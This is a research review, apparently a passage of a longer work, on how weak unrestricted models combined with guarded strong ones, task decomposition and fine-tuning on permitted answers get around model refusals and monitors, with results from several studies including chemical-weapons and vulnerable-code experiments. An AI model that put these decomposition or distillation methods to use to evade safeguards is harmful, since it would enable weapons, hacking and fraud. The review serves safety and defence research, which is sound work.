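Glukhov and colleagues accept part of this objection in the conference version of the 2023 paper. The result based on Rice's theorem shows that some cases defeat any filter, but attackers may not be able to find or use those cases reliably. Glukhov and colleagues concede that demanding a filter whose verdicts can always be verified may be "overly conservative". They add that AI safety researchers have not clearly said whether they want guarantees, and may settle for empirical evidence of safety.

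They reply that attackers could reliably use both encoded outputs and combined pieces, so neither is a rare edge case. They call for mechanisms that hold against attackers with limited resources. The 2024 experiments support the reply for combined pieces, since even small attacking models with no special training gained forbidden information on average.

The objection is stronger against the numerical limits. The theorem sets a maximum of *k*ε, but actual leakage may be far lower because real answers often repeat each other or are irrelevant. To use randomised response, a provider would also need to know the most that any single answer could leak. The experiments can't provide that figure because they measured average leakage over whole attacks.

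Measuring how much a reply reveals can still be useful. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, tested other kinds of attack on seven models and found that attackers needed far fewer queries when each reply exposed more information. A provider could use such measurements to compare defences without claiming to bound the worst case.

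## Combining a guarded strong model with an unrestricted weak one

In the 2024 leakage experiments, the attacking model only had to choose among four answers. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested a harder task, in which a weak model had to produce a finished harmful product, such as a program, with help from a strong model that was not given the purpose. This is compositional misuse, so success depends on whether the product works. Jones and colleagues ran the experiments in April and May 2024 and presented them at ICML in 2025. The models are now old, but Microsoft researchers reported a similar pattern with current ones in 2026.

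### A hard harmless part and an easy harmful part

In 2024, the most capable models usually refused harmful requests, while many open models complied more readily but did poor work. Jones and colleagues observed that many harmful tasks combine a hard but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. An attacker can therefore get around the refusals by giving the hard part to the guarded model and the easy part to the unrestricted one.

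A bakery that refuses to write insults on cakes will still sell a three-tier cake to a customer who adds the insult at home. The bakery does the inoffensive part, which takes years of practice, and the customer only has to do a minute of piping.

In the formal version, the attacker has a set of models and a test *r*, which equals 1 if an output is the harmful product the attacker wants and 0 otherwise. On each turn, the attacker uses all earlier prompts and outputs to pick a model and write a prompt for it. The attacker wins when an output passes the test and loses after a fixed number of failures. With only one model in the set, this is ordinary misuse.

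The winning output can come from any model in the set, so the guarded model's grader may never receive it. All the weak language models in the study were open, and an attacker can run open models privately. The guarded model's provider then receives only the harmless requests, as Jones and colleagues point out in the 2025 version.

### Why the attacker needs limits

The claim is meaningful only if the attacker's own ability is limited. Otherwise, someone who can already write a harmful program could paste it into any model, ask for a copy and count that as misuse. The argument about requesting a forbidden text letter by letter has the same weakness.

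Jones and colleagues describe two situations in which a limit is natural. The misuse may have to run automatically, so a person chooses one strategy in advance and cannot repair each output by hand. Or the models may be better than any human at the task, so nobody could do it without them. The researchers mainly study automation, running one fixed procedure on every task of a given kind.

The results therefore measure what a procedure gains from a second model, which may differ from what a person would gain. An expert programmer might need neither model. A beginner who could run the code and ask about errors might do better than the procedure. The researchers also made only weak attempts to jailbreak the guarded models, and accept that on some tasks better jailbreaks might succeed more often than combining models.

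### Splitting by a person and by the weak model

For some kinds of task, a person can find one way to divide the work that succeeds every time. The strong model produces something complicated and harmless, and the weak model alters it, so the strong model's output becomes part of the final product.

Other tasks have no obvious dividing line, so the weak model decides how to split them. It proposes three harmless tasks that resemble the harmful one, and the strong model solves them. The weak model then attempts the original task with these solutions in its prompt as examples. The final output doesn't have to contain any of the strong model's text.

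Both methods use the strong model during the attack. By contrast, *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) describes training the weak model on permitted answers beforehand, so the attack needs only the weak model.

What a stateful monitor can compare depends on whether a person or the weak model divides the task. If a person does, the guarded model may receive only one ordinary request, and the monitor would have no other request to connect it to, as in the payroll case when the annual report already contained one of the totals. If the weak model does, the monitor has three related requests to compare, though each is a complete and harmless task.

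### Adding flaws to working code

The largest experiment concerned programs that do a useful job but contain a deliberate security flaw. An attacker might submit such a program to an open-source project and exploit the flaw after others install it.

Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, generated 100 programming questions at the level of an advanced class and listed three vulnerabilities for each, which gave 300 cases. Jones and colleagues paired five open models from Meta and Mistral with three guarded ones: Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, in rising order of capability. The guarded model wrote a program to answer the question, which didn't mention the vulnerability, and the open model then edited the program to add it.

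The researchers compared each pair of models with two single-model baselines. In one, a model received the whole task in one request. In the other, a model did both parts of the split task, which showed whether splitting helped even without a stronger partner. A program counted as a success only if GPT-4 judged that it did its job without further changes and contained the specified flaw. The researchers did not also test GPT-4, because language models tend to favour their own outputs.

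The table gives the percentage of successes with its standard error.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | Mistral 7B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, one request | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 ± 0.8 | 24.3 ± 2.5 | 25.3 ± 2.5 |
| Alone, task split | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 ± 1.0 | 17.0 ± 2.2 | 16.3 ± 2.1 |
| With Haiku | 11.0 ± 1.8 | 2.3 ± 0.9 | 39.0 ± 2.8 | 42.0 ± 2.8 | 24.3 ± 2.5 |
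| With Sonnet | 8.0 ± 1.6 | 1.3 ± 0.7 | 39.3 ± 2.8 | 40.0 ± 2.8 | 29.7 ± 2.6 |
| With Opus | 10.0 ± 1.7 | 4.0 ± 1.1 | 42.7 ± 2.9 | 49.7 ± 2.9 | 31.3 ± 2.7 |

Opus and Sonnet refused every request to add a flaw, so both scored 0% on the two baselines. Haiku scored 0% with a single request and 3.0% when the task was split.

### How much the strong model contributed

Llama 2 70B succeeded in 2.0% of cases alone and 42.7% with Opus. Refusals explain part of the low score, since the model refused 46.3% of the single requests. But when the researchers split the task, it refused only 3.0% of the time and still succeeded in just 3.3% of cases. It mostly lacked the ability to write the program, which Opus supplied.

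The combination roughly doubled Mistral 7B's rate, from 24.3% to 49.7%. Mixtral, a larger model from the same company, rose only from 25.3% to 31.3%. If the two Mixtral figures came from independent samples, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Mixtral did slightly worse with Haiku than alone.

Opus's code nearly doubled Mixtral's split baseline of 16.3%. That comparison shows that Opus wrote better programs than Mixtral did, but it overstates the uplift because an attacker with only Mixtral would make the single request and succeed 25.3% of the time.

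With the same strong model, questions and procedure, the uplift for these three weak models ranged from 6 to almost 41 points, so no single figure can describe how much Opus contributes to this kind of misuse. The weak model's starting score does not predict the uplift either. Mistral 7B and Mixtral started within a point of each other, but Mistral 7B gained 25 points and Mixtral gained 6. Refusals cannot explain the difference, since neither model refused more than 0.3% of cases. Mixtral may have broken Opus's programs more often while editing them, or failed more often to add the flaw, but the success rate does not separate these two errors.

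Safety training in the weak model can also matter. Even when given Opus's program, Llama 2 13B refused 83.7% of cases, compared with 45.0% for the 7B model, which probably explains why the larger model did worse. This protection is limited, because anyone with an open model's weights can remove its refusals by further training.

The main weakness is the judging, because GPT-4 read the programs without running them. Hiring experts to label all 12,000 outputs would have cost too much, and some of the researchers struggled to judge correctness without a language model's help. Random errors by GPT-4 could hardly explain the difference between 2% and 43%, but a bias toward polished code would favour the programs that Claude had written. The questions may also have suited the Claude models, because Opus wrote them. Since the three cases for each question started from much the same Claude program,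 they were not fully independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the table shows.

### Images, scripts and posts

Jones and colleagues ran three more experiments. A person split up the image tasks, and the weak model split up the script and post tasks. All figures are success rates in percent.

| Task and models | Strong alone, one request | Weak alone, one request | Weak alone, split | Combined |
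|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit images, everyday activities (DALL-E 3, Stable Diffusion) | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 14.0 |
| Explicit images, unrealistic settings (same models) | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 30.0 |
| Explicit images, yoga (same models) | 1.0 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 54.0 |
| Hacking scripts (Opus, Mixtral) | 1.5 | 10.8 | 8.5 | 21.5 |
| Hacking scripts (Opus, Mistral 7B) | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| Manipulative posts, one target (Opus, Mistral 7B) | 0.0 | 47.3 | 68.0 | 71.7 |
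| Manipulative posts, two targets (same models) | 0.0 | 17.7 | 25.3 | 33.7 |

In the image experiment, DALL-E 3, OpenAI's guarded image model, made a realistic harmless picture, and the open model Stable Diffusion v1.5 edited it. Stable Diffusion alone often ignored parts of the description. The image results have the most reliable labels because the researchers labelled the pictures themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing which method had produced each one.

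Using Opus raised Mixtral's count of working scripts from 14 to 28 out of 130 tasks, again with GPT-4 as judge. Mistral 7B's count rose from three to seven, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Haiku also reached 10.8% without any other model when the researchers split the task. In that case Haiku wrote the harmful script itself, so an error-free per-response grader would have stopped it. That grader would not have stopped Mixtral, because it could inspect only Opus's solutions to harmless tasks.

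The posts were meant to lower a social media user's opinion of a politician. GPT-4 simulated the users' reactions, using the posting histories of accounts from a Russian disinformation operation. When a post targeted one user, most of the improvement came from splitting the task, which took Mistral 7B from 47.3% to 68.0% on its own. Opus added less than 4 points, about one standard error, but added about 8 points when the same post had to work on two users. Jones and colleagues take this as a sign that combining models matters more on harder tasks, though two simulated settings are limited evidence.

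### What happens as models improve

Jones and colleagues also report that success rises with the capability of both models, and they expect the risk to grow. Opus gave the highest success rate on vulnerable code with four of the five open models. But the differences between strong models are often small. Llama 2 70B did almost as well with Haiku (39.0%) as with Opus (42.7%), and three of the open models did worse with Sonnet than with the less capable Haiku. The evidence that a more capable weak model helps is clearer for scripts, where Mixtral beat Mistral 7B with every partner, than for vulnerable code, where the order was reversed.

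In *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (2026), Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft tested newer models. A small open model, altered so that it no longer refused, worked through security exercises and could consult GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 when it got stuck. Each consultation started with no record of the others. They measured uplift only on exercises that the small model had failed three times alone and that the strong model could solve but refused under an added safety instruction.

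On hacking-competition exercises, Gemma-4-31B solved 8 of 14 such tasks with GPT-5.5 and 7 of 9 with Opus 4.8. The smaller Gemma-4-12B solved 2 of 21 and 4 of 15, respectively. On flaws in real software, Gemma-4-31B and another open model, Qwen3.6-27B, each solved 14 of 43 tasks alone. With GPT-5.5, Gemma-4-31B solved 3 of its 9 remaining tasks, while Qwen3.6-27B solved none of its 9. As with Mistral 7B and Mixtral, models that scored equally on their own did not gain equally from working with a stronger model. Automatic graders checked the answers and ran the attack programs, so these results do not depend on GPT-4's judgment.

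The numbers are also small, and three more attempts without help might have solved some of the same tasks. The refusals came from an instruction the researchers added. With only its normal safeguards, GPT-5.5 solved 32 of the 43 competition exercises when asked directly, so an attacker would not have needed a weak model for those.

In a biology test, a language model graded Gemma-4-31B's answers on a 100-point scale. Gemma averaged 62.3 alone, 75.3 with software that organised its work and gave it the grading criteria, and 83.1 when it could also consult GPT-5.5. Access to GPT-5.5 therefore added about 8 points, but comparing only the lowest and highest scores would put its contribution at 21.

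### Can a perfectly aligned model enable harm?

Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned model can enable harm without ever producing a harmful output. The argument needs three premises:

1. A perfectly aligned model never produces a harmful output but still answers harmless requests.
2. Some harmful tasks have a hard part that is harmless by itself, and the request for that part does not reveal the purpose.
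3. Someone has the means to do the easy harmful part but could not do the hard part without the model.

If all three premises are true, the model's answer makes possible a harm that would not otherwise have happened. The code experiment supports the second premise, because Opus refused every direct request for flawed code but wrote the ordinary programs. It also supports the third, because Llama 2 70B succeeded in 42.7% of cases when it edited Opus's programs but rarely when it wrote its own.

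The third premise is the easiest to doubt in a particular case, since the hard part may be available from a textbook or a colleague, or the weak model may not need help. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) tested models with requests for harmless-looking pieces of fraud schemes. A small uncensored version of Llama 3.1 received the highest estimated score for usable help, 3.26, compared with 1.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A guarded model might still have improved the uncensored model's work, but it had less to add than in the code experiment.

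A reader might object to the first premise on the grounds that perfect alignment should mean more than avoiding harmful outputs. A broader definition changes whether the result counts as a failure of alignment, but the harm remains possible. A model that cared about what happens after it answers would still not know which of the thousands of people asking for a file-upload program intended to put a flaw in it. It could refuse them all, but that would deny help to many honest programmers to stop very few attackers.

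In the 2025 version, Jones and colleagues call a model safe for a task if it cannot accomplish the task itself. They reject defining a safe model as one that always refuses to produce harmful outputs, because a spell-checker would then be unsafe, since it will correct a threatening letter. That definition would also count a new model as safe even if it made unprecedented harms possible in combination with existing models. Not all their results fit their own definition. Mistral 7B and Mixtral each accomplished about a quarter of the coding tasks alone, so the pairs that included them were not combinations of safe models. The pairing of Llama 2 70B with Opus comes much closer to being one.

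### Who is responsible, and who can prevent it

The bakery seems to have done nothing wrong, since the customer chose and wrote the insult. Similarly, one could say that responsibility for a flawed program lies with the user and with the developer who released a model that would add the flaw. If the strong model's developer were responsible too, the makers of compilers and search engines would also be responsible. Jones and colleagues accept part of this argument. They note that even a model that could only explain things well might enable misuse by preparing difficult material for a weaker one, and that its benefits might still outweigh the harm.

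The reply is that a developer deciding whether to release a model has to predict its consequences, whoever is to blame for them. The usual measure is marginal risk, the difference in risk between a world with the model and some baseline without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a framework for assessing it. With Llama 2 70B already available, adding Opus raised the success rate by 40.7 percentage points, but a developer who had tested Opus alone would have reported a success rate of 0%.

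But the same calculation applies to the weak model. With Opus alone, the success rate was 0%, so adding Llama 2 70B raised it by 42.7 points. The two contributions total 83.4 points, almost twice the pair's success rate, because most successes needed both models. Marginal risk therefore cannot be used to divide blame between the developers. Removing either model would have prevented nearly all of this pair's successes, so the weak model's role is not a reason to ignore the strong one's.

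*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a provider can quickly withdraw a closed model, whereas nobody can effectively recall open weights. If the weak model's weights are open, the strong model's provider may therefore be the only developer still able to change anything. Its options are poor, though, because it would have to restrict ordinary programming help for everyone.

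The code experiment also covers only part of a risk assessment. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the framework's six steps, which include assessing existing defences and the difficulty of defending against the added risk. A flawed program still has to get past the people who review code for an open-source project. Jones and colleagues suggest that code-sharing platforms could use strong models to look for such flaws. A model would then check the finished program, but only if the attacker uploaded it.

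### Compared with what?

The marginal risk depends on the baseline. If Llama 2 70B is available and no strong model is, Opus adds 40.7 points. Opus adds only 3.4 points if Sonnet is already available, and Sonnet adds 0.3 if Haiku is. A company that compared each release with the previous one would find one large increase and almost none afterwards, although attackers would still succeed about 40% of the time.

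Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers use several baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. They warn of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises unnoticed because the baseline moves with it. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes safety frameworks that let a company lower its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker safeguards. In the code experiment, such a company and its competitor could each correctly report that its own model added little to what attackers could already do, and an attacker would need only one of the two models.

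## Training an open model on permitted answers

In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the weak model needed new help from the guarded model for every harmful task. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, can remove that need. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested this in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (published January 2026, presented at ICLR 2026). They asked a guarded frontier model (one of the most capable available) questions from harmless fields close to a dangerous one. They then used the questions and answers to fine-tune an open model that had already been altered to stop refusing requests. The fine-tuned model attempted harmful tasks without further help from the guarded model.

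The dangerous field was chemical weapons, represented by eight tasks from an earlier safety study. In the main experiment, the open model trained on about 5,000 question-answer pairs. The researchers used a language model to remove any subject matter that could directly help a weapons programme. Ordinary filter failures are therefore a less likely explanation than in the 2024 leakage experiments, although the screening model may have missed something.

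### The recovered gap

The main measure is the share of the gap between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model that training closes:

recovered gap = (trained model − open model) / (frontier model − open model)

Suppose the open model scores 20 before training and 40 after, while the unrestricted frontier model scores 70. Training closed 20 points of the 50-point gap, so the recovered gap is 40%. This does not mean that 40% of the trained model's answers would work, or that the model is 40% as good as the frontier model. Its score rose from 29% of the frontier model's score to 57%.

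The study's frontier score came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that the researchers jailbroke to make it answer. If the jailbreak had made its answers worse, the gap would have looked too small and the recovered share too large. But on 20 harmless chemistry tasks, Claude scored slightly higher with the jailbreak (2.85) than without it (2.75), on a scale of 0 to 8.

Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of the gap. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B recovered 24.7%, the least of the four open models tested. These figures are averages that give equal weight to each task on which the frontier model was clearly better to begin with. Averaging percentages can overstate progress. For example, if a model gains 4 points on a gap of 5 (80%) and 10 points on a gap of 50 (20%), the average is 50%, but the model has closed only 14 of 55 points, or about 25%.

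### Grading chemistry on paper

Nobody carried out any of the procedures in a laboratory. Kaunismaa and colleagues graded the text in two ways. A keyword grader counted technical terms that often appear in strong models' answers to the same task. A second grader, based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared each answer with reference answers from frontier models, one part of the task at a time. It gave a score from 0 to 8, where 4 meant as good as the references. The 38.8% comes from this comparison grader. The same model recovered 61.5% when graded by keywords.

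The researchers tested both graders against chemical weapons experts, against answers with deliberate mistakes, and against expert-checked procedures from a chemistry journal.

| Test | Comparison grader | Keyword grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts on which of two answers is better | 88% | 75% |
| Planted mistakes that lowered the score | 50.9% | 10.5% |
| Score for published procedures | 4.6 | 40.4% |
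| Score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same tasks | 2.6 | 82.1% |
| Score for Llama 3.3 70B on the same tasks | 0.8 | 39.6% |

Choosing the longer answer agreed with the experts 72% of the time, so the keyword grader was hardly better than measuring length. The grader also scored Claude's answers twice as high as procedures that chemists had checked. The 61.5% figure therefore deserves little weight.

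The comparison grader is much better, but it missed about half the planted mistakes, and one wrong step can ruin a chemical procedure. The experts compared only 120 pairs of answers, from four of the eight tasks. They judged from the text which answer would be more useful to a novice, so their agreement does not show that either answer would work. Claude, the frontier model, scored low against the published procedures, so its own answers may not work either. Those tasks were unusually hard, and Claude may do better on the weapons tasks, but a model can recover 40% of the gap to Claude and still give instructions that fail.

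The grader may also have favoured the trained model, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote both the training answers and some of the reference answers. An answer that matched Claude's choices might score well even if those choices were wrong.

Answer length was a more obvious problem. On one task, the researchers estimated that doubling an answer from 4,000 to 8,000 characters could produce an apparent gain of 44%, which is larger than the main result. They therefore had the models aim for 6,200 characters and discarded any answer more than 1,000 characters longer or shorter.

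### What the frontier model adds

A trained model might improve for reasons unrelated to the frontier model, such as learning the format of a detailed answer or training on any additional chemistry text. To test this, Kaunismaa and colleagues repeated the procedure with questions and answers written by the open model itself. This produced little or no gain, and sometimes a loss, as measured by the comparison grader.

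Training on open chemistry textbooks instead changed the recovered gap by −4.6%. Rewriting the textbooks as questions and answers gave −1.7%, with a standard error of 2.7, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers conclude that public information is not enough for this kind of attack. That conclusion is broader than the test supports, since the test covered only textbooks up to undergraduate level, but the frontier model's answers clearly contributed something these books did not.

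Fine-tuning appears to have done more than repair damage caused by removing the open model's refusals. On the 20 harmless chemistry tasks, Llama scored 0.87 before the removal, 0.81 after it and 1.41 after fine-tuning, so the gain was ten times the loss.

The subject of the answers also mattered. Training on answers from the closest harmless field recovered 33.7% of the gap, and training on answers from a slightly less similar field recovered 28.6%. More distant fields recovered less (for example, 16.9%, 11.2% and 7.4%), although the answers were similar in length and layout, so imitating Claude's style cannot explain most of the effect. The 16.9% probably overstates transfer between fields, because one of the eight tasks turned out to belong mainly to that field.

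Part of what the model learned seems to be a general skill. For four tasks, the researchers checked how often its answers contained a correct overall sequence of reactions. Training raised this from 0% to 11% on one task, lowered it from 23% to 0% on another, and made almost no difference on the other two. When the researchers supplied a correct sequence, the trained model generally used it at least as well as the untrained one. Training on harmless answers could therefore add or erase a harmful fact, but the average score still rose.

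### Stronger models and more data

The recovered share of the gap grew with each newer model from Anthropic and OpenAI that supplied the answers. With answers from Claude 4 Opus, released in 2025, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 71.1% of it. The open model stayed the same, so an attacker would gain from each frontier release without inventing anything.

The 71.1% still measures progress towards Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 4 Opus, the teacher model, would presumably score higher, so Llama probably recovered a smaller share of the gap to Claude 4 Opus. The average also includes one task on which Llama far surpassed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, recovering about 180% of the gap. If the average covers all eight tasks, the other seven averaged about 56%.

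More training data also helped, though some tasks improved up to 10,000 examples while others levelled off at 500. In their conference slides, the researchers put the amount needed for a significant gain at about 1,000 examples. The data-size experiment was the only one in which they did not control answer length, so longer answers may explain some of the improvement. Placing up to 50 examples in the open model's prompt, without any training, recovered at most 17.5%.

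### Why graders have less to find

Suppose a piano teacher refuses to teach a particular sonata. A student takes lessons on other pieces for a year, then learns the sonata at home from a library copy. Recordings of the lessons would contain none of the sonata.

Question splitting leaves more evidence than fine-tuning does. An auditor could subtract the payroll manager's two totals, for example, just as the manager could. In the fine-tuning study, the harmful answer comes later, from a model on the attacker's own computer, and none of the 5,000 permitted answers had to contain any part of it. Someone who read the whole history could therefore find nothing to subtract or join together. An error-free per-response grader would pass all 5,000 answers, correctly under any policy that allows ordinary chemistry.

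Limiting the leakage from each answer would not help much either. At the strict limit of 0.005 used in the earlier example, 5,000 answers could leak 25 in total, even if the dependence term were zero. By comparison, going from a pure guess among four choices to certainty corresponds to only 1.39.

One clue in the history is that somebody is collecting many similar answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges to train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. A single prompt could look harmless, but tens of thousands of variations across coordinated accounts formed a pattern. The fine-tuning study needed about 5,000 answers, or one for every 3,200 exchanges in those campaigns, so its pattern would be much less noticeable.

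A visible pattern in the queries would not reveal their purpose either, because companies also distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and researchers send models long lists of similar questions to test them. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, found that harmless test runs set off a detector about as often as distillation did. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) reports that detectors also have trouble distinguishing some distillation queries from normal traffic. Even a correct alarm would show only that someone was training a model, and most people who train models have no interest in weapons.

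Timing also makes enforcement harder. A provider can prevent the next attack by blocking an attacker who splits questions, but once someone has trained an open model, they no longer need the provider and can copy the model for others.

### Refusals, vetting and altered answers

Refusing harmful questions still gives some protection. Kaunismaa and colleagues trained Llama on harmful answers from a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet, excluding the substances in the test tasks, and it recovered 50.9% of the gap. When trained on comparable harmless answers, it recovered 33.7%, about a third less. But switching from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus raised the main result by 32 points, almost twice the 17-point difference between training on harmful and harmless answers.

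The researchers also tested a much stricter defence, a demonstration system whose classifiers had withstood thousands of hours of jailbreak attempts. It refused 99.92% of the harmless questions from the main procedure. The researchers collected about 4,000 of its answers to a different set of harmless questions, and training on these recovered 49.0%. Answers to the usual kind of question from a model without the classifiers recovered 47.2%. The questions differed, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the classifiers, but a system that refused even very basic chemistry questions had not prevented the transfer. The researchers conclude that a provider would have to block even more ordinary content.

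The sharp fall between fields means a provider might only need to restrict a narrow area of science. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that providers could reserve help in that area for vetted users or check their customers' identities. Providers would then judge the user instead of the answer, which suits a case where the answers contain nothing wrong. But the checks would shut out students and other honest users who cannot pass them, and a vetted user could still misuse the answers.

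Developers of open models could test before release how much their model gains from training on a frontier model's answers, but the results would soon be out of date. Llama 3.3 70B went from 38.8% to 71.1% because a better teacher became available, and its developer could not withdraw the released weights. The researchers therefore say developers should account for future frontier models, and concede that neither vetting nor testing is perfect. Their slides also raise the possibility of removing dangerous knowledge from open models or planting false facts in them. The researchers leave open whether the attack works in biology, where success may depend more on knowledge.

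Providers are also trying to make their answers less useful for training other models. Anthropic says it is developing such measures and wants to avoid making the service worse for legitimate customers. According to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*, three US agencies advised companies in September 2026 to alter responses subtly when they suspect malicious distillation. That advice concerns commercial copying, but the same changes might hinder someone training a model for weapons work. This approach depends on the provider suspecting the right people, and a wrongly suspected chemist would get a worse answer without knowing it.

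## Measuring uplift and detection on questions that models refuse

Tests can easily overstate uplift when their questions are too easy. The guarded model's help makes no difference if the unrestricted model could have answered alone, and an attacker has no reason to split a question that the guarded model answers when asked directly. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduces Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD), a set of questions built to avoid both problems. The paper uses BSD to compare decomposition with jailbreaks, and to test whether a monitor that tracks each user's prompts can catch what a check on single prompts misses. The paper, revised in 2026, includes results for GPT-5.

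### Hard, refused and answerable

To measure uplift, the researchers needed questions that meet three conditions:

- Weak unrestricted models fail the question, so a correct answer points to outside help.
- Guarded models refuse it, so the attacker has something to get around and a defence has something to stop.
- Strong models that are willing to answer can do so, which shows that the question has an answer within reach.

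Earlier test sets did not meet all three. Two versions of Claude Sonnet refused fewer than 0.1% of WMDP questions. HarmBench consists of openly harmful requests, but with a simple jailbreak, most of the models tested scored above 80% on its chemical, biological and cybercrime requests. This left little room to measure uplift, even over a weak model.

Decomposing WMDP questions lowered the score of a model that would have answered them directly, so decomposition seems to help by getting around refusals rather than by improving answers. In the 2024 leakage experiments, the obstacle was a set of filters that the researchers had placed around the model.

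### From 4,800 candidates to 50 questions

GPT-4.1 rewrote WMDP questions into more harmful multiple-choice questions on the same topics. This gave 4,800 candidates, which then went through three filters.

| Condition | How the researchers tested it | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 all chose the same answer | 4,042 |
| Refused | Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet refused to answer | 1,227 |
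| Hard | Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B answered wrongly in at least four of five runs | 50 |

About 1% of the candidates survived. The paper's appendix gives different counts, with 57 survivors from 7,500 candidates over three rounds. The researchers then removed seven that closely resembled others, which left the same final number, 50, but the earlier counts are probably approximate. The researchers also made 15 cybersecurity questions, on which uplift was smaller, partly because the guarded models refused them less often.

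The last filter removed about 96% of the questions that reached it, although it was not especially strict, since a model guessing among four choices would get at least four of five runs wrong on 63% of questions. The weak models must therefore have known or worked out most of the answers that Claude refused to give, so a guarded model would have added little on those questions.

To check that the final questions were hard because they required ability in biology, Brown and colleagues compared ten models' scores on them with the models' general ability in biology. The rank correlation was 0.94, compared with 0.11 for the WMDP biology questions. The correlation is high partly because the filters kept questions on which strong models agreed and weak models failed.

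### Decomposition against jailbreaks

The researchers tried to get answers to the 50 biology questions from seven guarded models. Each attack could call the guarded model up to 12 times per question. In the decomposition attack, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, split each question into smaller ones and combined the replies. An improved version split questions into more parts and used a copy of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on 700 harmless examples of split questions. For comparison, they also ran four jailbreak methods, including PAIR and one that escalates gradually over several turns. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

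| Guarded model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Decomposition | Improved decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |

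Decomposition had its largest lead over jailbreaks on GPT-5, the model that best resisted them. The improved version also clearly beat the jailbreaks on o3, but it had no advantage on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and did worse than the best jailbreak on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini. Brown and colleagues write that their improved method is the best attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but one jailbreak scored slightly higher in their results. The results fit the idea that decomposition becomes more important as developers get better at stopping jailbreaks, though most of the support comes from GPT-5.

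The scoring also favours decomposition. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, which is why GPT-5 scored far below the 25% that guessing would give. Jailbreaks lose points this way, but decomposition doesn't, because the small model always chooses an answer, even if GPT-5 has refused every piece. If the attacker had guessed whenever the best jailbreak failed, that jailbreak's score could have risen from 18.7% to as much as 39%, cutting decomposition's lead from 32 points to about 12.

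For the same reason, GPT-5 contributed much less than the 49 points between its direct score and its score under improved decomposition. An attacker with only the small model could score 25% by guessing. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote the pieces, answered them and combined the replies itself, it scored 27.6% to 33.2%, depending on the number of pieces. GPT-5 added roughly 17 to 26 points over these baselines.

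### The pieces that GPT-5 refused

GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the pieces, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0%. Brown and colleagues report that the attack succeeded more often against models that answered more pieces, so refusals gave some protection against the attack. An attacker could try to jailbreak the refused pieces, but in a separate test with easier questions and a small open model as the target, this raised the score only from 84% to 87%. The researchers also expect jailbreaking to make the attack easier to detect.

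As in the leakage experiments, nobody graded the pieces against a written policy, so the scores do not measure how well an error-free per-response grader would have done. Such a grader would have stopped some of the paper's sample pieces because they openly state a harmful aim. But GPT-5 may have refused pieces that a reasonable policy allows, and the grader would have let those through.

### Detecting a single prompt

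The first detection test used Llama-Guard-3-8B, the safety classifier from the leakage experiments. The researchers labelled prompts derived from BSD questions as harmful and prompts derived from WMDP questions as harmless, and the classifier had to distinguish the two groups by reading one prompt at a time. The researchers then fine-tuned the classifier on 20% of the prompts from each group and tested it again.

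| Detector | AUC on pieces | AUC on jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.76 | 0.89 |

Pieces were harder to detect than jailbreaks both times. They remained much harder to detect after fine-tuning, even though the defender had the unusual advantage of training on examples from the same attack and attacking model as the test examples.

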